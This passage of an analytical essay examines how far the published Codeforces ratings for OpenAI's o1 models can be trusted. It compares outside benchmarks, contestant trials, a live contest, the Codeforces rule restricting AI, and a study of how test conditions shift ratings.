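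CodeElo used 54 contests with 387 problems, held between May and November 2024. It left out Div. 1 and allowed eight tries per problem. All the contests came after o1-mini's knowledge cut-off of October 2023, and some came after its release, so leaked solutions probably don't explain the result. A bigger weakness is that CodeElo assumed the model answered within the first minute. If instant answers add 200 to 300 points, as *LiveCodeBench Pro* estimated, o1-mini's rating would drop to about 1300 or 1400 without that advantage.

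CodeElo did not rate o1 or o1-preview. It placed GPT-4o in the lowest quarter of human users, which on CodeElo's scale means a rating well below the 808 that OpenAI reported.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published another set of ratings in January 2025, in the paper that introduced its reasoning model R1. The paper lists GPT-4o at 759, o1-mini at 1820 and o1 at 2061. DeepSeek based its ratings on ten Div. 2 contests, with test cases written by experts, and ran GPT-4o and o1-mini itself. It had difficulty accessing o1 from China, and wrote that it had taken o1's results from official reports. But 2061 matches none of the ratings OpenAI is known to have published for o1, so its source is unclear and it can't count as an independent measurement.

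For o1-mini, then, there are two outside measurements, 242 points apart, with OpenAI's figure between them. Neither team measured o1.

### Why the percentiles disagree

OpenAI put GPT-4o's rating of 808 at the 11th percentile and o1-mini's 1650 at about the 86th. In CodeElo's November 2024 table, 808 is near the 31st percentile and 1650 is near the 92nd. A commenter on sberens's launch-week post had noticed that OpenAI took its percentiles from a Codeforces post that was then five years old.

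A change in who uses the site can produce this kind of difference without any change in skill. Suppose 110 of 1,000 users are rated below 808 and 860 are rated below 1650. If 290 beginners then join, all rated below 808, a rating of 808 moves from the 11th percentile to the 31st (400 of 1,290 users), while a rating of 1650 moves only from the 86th to the 89th (1,150 of 1,290).

In 2020, Codeforces began giving new accounts a displayed rating of 0 instead of 1500, so people who enter one or two contests and leave now count as very low-rated users. The older distribution may also explain why o1-preview got a lower percentile than AlphaCode had, despite its slightly higher rating.

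The newer table is the fairer comparison for models released in September 2024. o1-mini ranks slightly higher against people in that table, but its lead over GPT-4o is 61 percentile points instead of 75.

### Trials by contestants

Codeforces users started testing the models as soon as OpenAI released them. On 13 September 2024, Dominater069 posted results from two other users who had tested o1-mini on problems from several contest sites, usually with one try per problem. From these results, Dominater069 estimated its rating at about 1500 in Div. 2 contests and 1900 or more in Div. 3 and Div. 4. CodeElo's later results for o1-mini by division were close to these estimates.

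Dominater069 attributed the difference to the type of problem. Div. 3 and Div. 4 contests contain many standard problems, which mostly require recognising a known technique. o1-mini solved one of these problems in 27 seconds. Div. 2 contests have more "ad hoc" problems, which require several new observations in a row. o1-mini could often solve the easiest of them, sometimes by guessing a short formula, but it failed the five most recent Div. 1 opening problems rated below 1400.

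A follow-up comment, evidently also by Dominater069, gave results for eight Codeforces problems, each tried once. The middle column below comes from applying the rating formula to OpenAI's rating for o1-mini.

| Problem rating | Chance for a person rated 1650 | o1-mini's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1200 | 93% | failed |
| 1200 | 93% | failed |
| 1400 | 81% | solved |
| 1500 | 70% | solved |
| 1500 | 70% | failed |
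| 1700 | 43% | solved |
| 1800 | 30% | failed |
| 1800 | 30% | solved |

A person rated 1650 would solve about five of these on average, and o1-mini solved four, so its total fits OpenAI's rating reasonably well. But it failed both of the easiest problems and solved one of the two hardest, a pattern that doesn't fit the rating. piaoyun, summing up the community's trials, described a more extreme pattern in which o1 could solve a problem rated 2700 and still fail some rated 800.

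However, the commenter chose the eight problems from older contests to illustrate the point about standard problems, so they were not a fair sample.

In the thread started by sberens, a user gave o1-mini five problems rated 1600, and it solved three. Even if the problems were a fair sample, five would be too few to estimate its rating precisely. A 60% success rate on such problems corresponds to a rating of about 1670, close to OpenAI's 1650, but solving one fewer would have given about 1530, and solving one more about 1840.

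There is even less evidence on o1-preview. One user had it try a problem rated 1100, and it produced a correct method after 49 seconds. Someone with o1-preview's rating of 1258 would solve such a problem about 71% of the time, and someone rated 1650 would solve it 96% of the time, so a single success hardly distinguishes between the two ratings. Another user got it to solve the third problem of a Div. 2 contest on the second attempt, after showing it a hidden test that its first program had failed. A third user tried the model for about a day and found it good at easy problems but weak at those as hard as the first problem of a Div. 1 contest or harder. That roughly fits a rating of 1258, but it would also fit a rating a few hundred points higher.

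### o1-mini in a live contest

The most widely noticed result came from a real contest. Mark Chen of OpenAI wrote in September 2024 that a Codeforces contestant had used o1-mini that day and achieved "near master-level performance". The Master rank begins at a rating of 2100, far above o1-mini's 1650. Someone replied that the contestant had left three problems unsolved and was still an Expert. Chen answered that the contestant had gained 158 rating points, their biggest jump in four years.

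Both were probably right. A performance is the rating that would match a contestant's place in one contest. Codeforces moves an established rating only part of the way towards it, so a contestant can perform near Master level once and remain an Expert.

The contest was probably Codeforces Round 972, on 14 September 2024. According to vomanos, o1-mini had significant trouble with problems B1 and B2, which the contest-tracking site clist rated at about 1000 and 1100. Commenters under Dominater069's post noted that it had solved C and E1, which clist rated at about 1800 and 2100. A person rated 1650 would have about a 98% chance of solving a problem rated 1000 and a 7% chance of solving one rated 2100. The hard problems in this contest happened to suit o1-mini. Dominater069 considered C and E1 standard exercises, and o1-mini could have placed much lower with a different set of problems.

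The result also reflects the combined work of the contestant and the model. The contestant could choose which programs to submit, ask the model for another after a rejection, and solve some problems unaided. Even contestants far stronger than the model can find its help useful. arvindf232 (2024) found in *How LGMs could already cheat using current AI* that o1-mini could not solve problems for contestants at level 2500 and above, but could quickly write the slow, simple programs they use to find mistakes in their own solutions.

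### The Codeforces rule on AI

Codeforces restricted the use of AI on the day of that contest, two days after o1-mini's release. MikeMirzayanov (2024) wrote in *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* that neural networks had recently struggled with the site's simplest tasks but were now "reaching new heights that cannot be overlooked".

The rule bans contestants from giving an AI system any part of a problem to get code or a description of the solution. It also bans asking AI to fix a program the judge has rejected. Contestants may still use AI to translate problem statements and to complete routine code, and outside contests they may use it freely. MikeMirzayanov conceded in the comments that the site could not strictly enforce every rule in online contests.

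The Decoder linked the rule to OpenAI's release of o1. The timing supports this, but the rule does not mention o1. The same article gave o1's rating as 1807, which is o1-ioi's rating.

The rule is evidence that the site's founder took the new models seriously, but it doesn't support any particular rating. Several users had asked for the models to be tested in live contests, but from 14 September 2024 the rule prohibited entering a model in a rated contest.

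### One contest, two very different results for o1

In January 2025 chromate00, main author of Codeforces Round 1000 (Div. 2), described how the organisers had tested their problems on o1 and changed the problem set during testing.

In the first version of the contest, o1 solved only the third of six problems. The organisers thought this was unfair, because o1 had failed the first problem, which was supposed to be easier. They replaced the first problem, made the third harder and moved it to fourth place, and eventually found a new third problem that o1 could not solve. One tester made 11 failed submissions with o1 on the second problem alone. In the final version, o1 solved only the first problem. chromate00 converted this result into an expected score of 498 points and a rating of 911, which is 762 below OpenAI's figure of 1673.

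Within hours, another user reported very different results from the same contest. In that user's test, o1 solved the first, fourth and fifth problems on the first try, and the second and third after more attempts. The user estimated that solving all five took a performance above 2200, and said the model was ordinary o1, not o1 pro, and had received no hints.

A third user copied the prompt, but o1 failed on the fifth problem after thinking for less than ten seconds. In the successful attempt, it had thought for more than seven minutes. This difference is the most likely reason for the different results, but nobody in the discussion found out why the thinking times differed.

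Neither number is a good estimate of o1's strength. The organisers had kept problems partly because o1 failed them, which lowered the rating, and the other user could keep trying after the contest ended, which raised the performance. Ratings also become harder to compare over time if authors select problems that current models can't solve. Newer contests would then be harder for models but not for people, so a model would get a lower rating on them than on contests from before September 2024.

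### How much test conditions can change a rating

The same model can receive very different ratings. DeepSeek first reported a Codeforces rating of 2029 for R1, and later gave 1530 for the same version. Zheng and colleagues cite this 499-point drop as a reason for their study, *When Elo Lies*. Much of the drop is probably due to a difference in contests, because DeepSeek used Div. 2 contests for the first figure and labelled the second a Div. 1 rating.

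Zheng and colleagues collected 37 contests from February to September 2025 and tested five models: DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3 235b, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's o4-mini. They did not test any o1 models. For each of their three research questions, they used only eight contests, two from each division.

The researchers also had to make their own tests. A language model wrote the inputs for most of the 13,691 test cases, and the correct outputs came from the official solutions. For problems with several valid answers, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the program that checked them. A weak test can let a wrong solution through, and a faulty checker can reject a correct one, so the individual ratings are less reliable than CodeElo's. The study is more useful for showing how much a rating changes when one condition changes.

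**Order of submissions.** If a model writes nine programs for a problem and only one is correct, it loses no points by submitting that one first, but submitting the eight wrong ones first loses it 400 points under the main Codeforces scoring rules, or less if the score reaches the 30% minimum. Zheng and colleagues compared the best and worst orders. The largest difference was 394 rating points, for Qwen3 in one Div. 2 contest, but the difference was usually much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, it averaged 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 with nine. Order makes no difference when the programs are all right or all wrong.

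OpenAI allowed ten submissions, so the order in which o1 made them could have affected its rating, but the averages suggest a difference of tens of points, not hundreds.

**Choice of contests.** DeepSeek v3.1 had the largest difference, 1,122 points, with ratings of 2070 in Div. 2 and 948 in Div. 4. Both the problems and the human competitors differ between divisions. In an easy contest, many people solve almost everything, so a model can drop many places by unexpectedly failing one problem.

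In a hard contest, a model's whole rating can depend on one problem. DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in a Div. 1 contest on its first run and none on another run, and the two ratings differed by 1,348 points. MiniMax-M2's Div. 1 ratings averaged 2054 with a standard deviation of 1,352. If these figures describe its results in the two contests, its ratings were about 3010 and 1098. DeepSeek v3.1 also got 1098 in one of these contests, which suggests that 1098 was the rating for solving no problems.

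The 1,122-point figure is shaky because each average it compares covers only two contests. DeepSeek v3.1's two Div. 2 ratings, 2242 and 1898, differed by 344 points. DeepSeek v3.1 also did poorly in Div. 4, whereas Dominater069 and CodeElo found that o1-mini did better in the easier divisions. The choice of contests clearly affects ratings, but the study can't show whether it would have raised or lowered o1's.

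**Repeated runs.** Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. Zheng and colleagues ran each model three times on the same eight contests. MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1832 on the first run, 1503 on the second and 1483 on the third, a range of 349 points. The range was 215 points for DeepSeek v3.1 and 29 for Kimi K2.

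Chance alone could produce the 218-point rise in o1's rating between September and December 2024 if the rating varied as much as MiniMax-M2's, but not if it varied only as much as Kimi K2's. OpenAI published no repeated runs for o1, but its ten submissions per problem should have made the rating steadier than in this study, where each model had three. CodeElo's rating for o1-mini differs from OpenAI's by 72 points. Two of the five models varied by far more than that when retested under the same conditions, so the gap is not evidence that OpenAI exaggerated.
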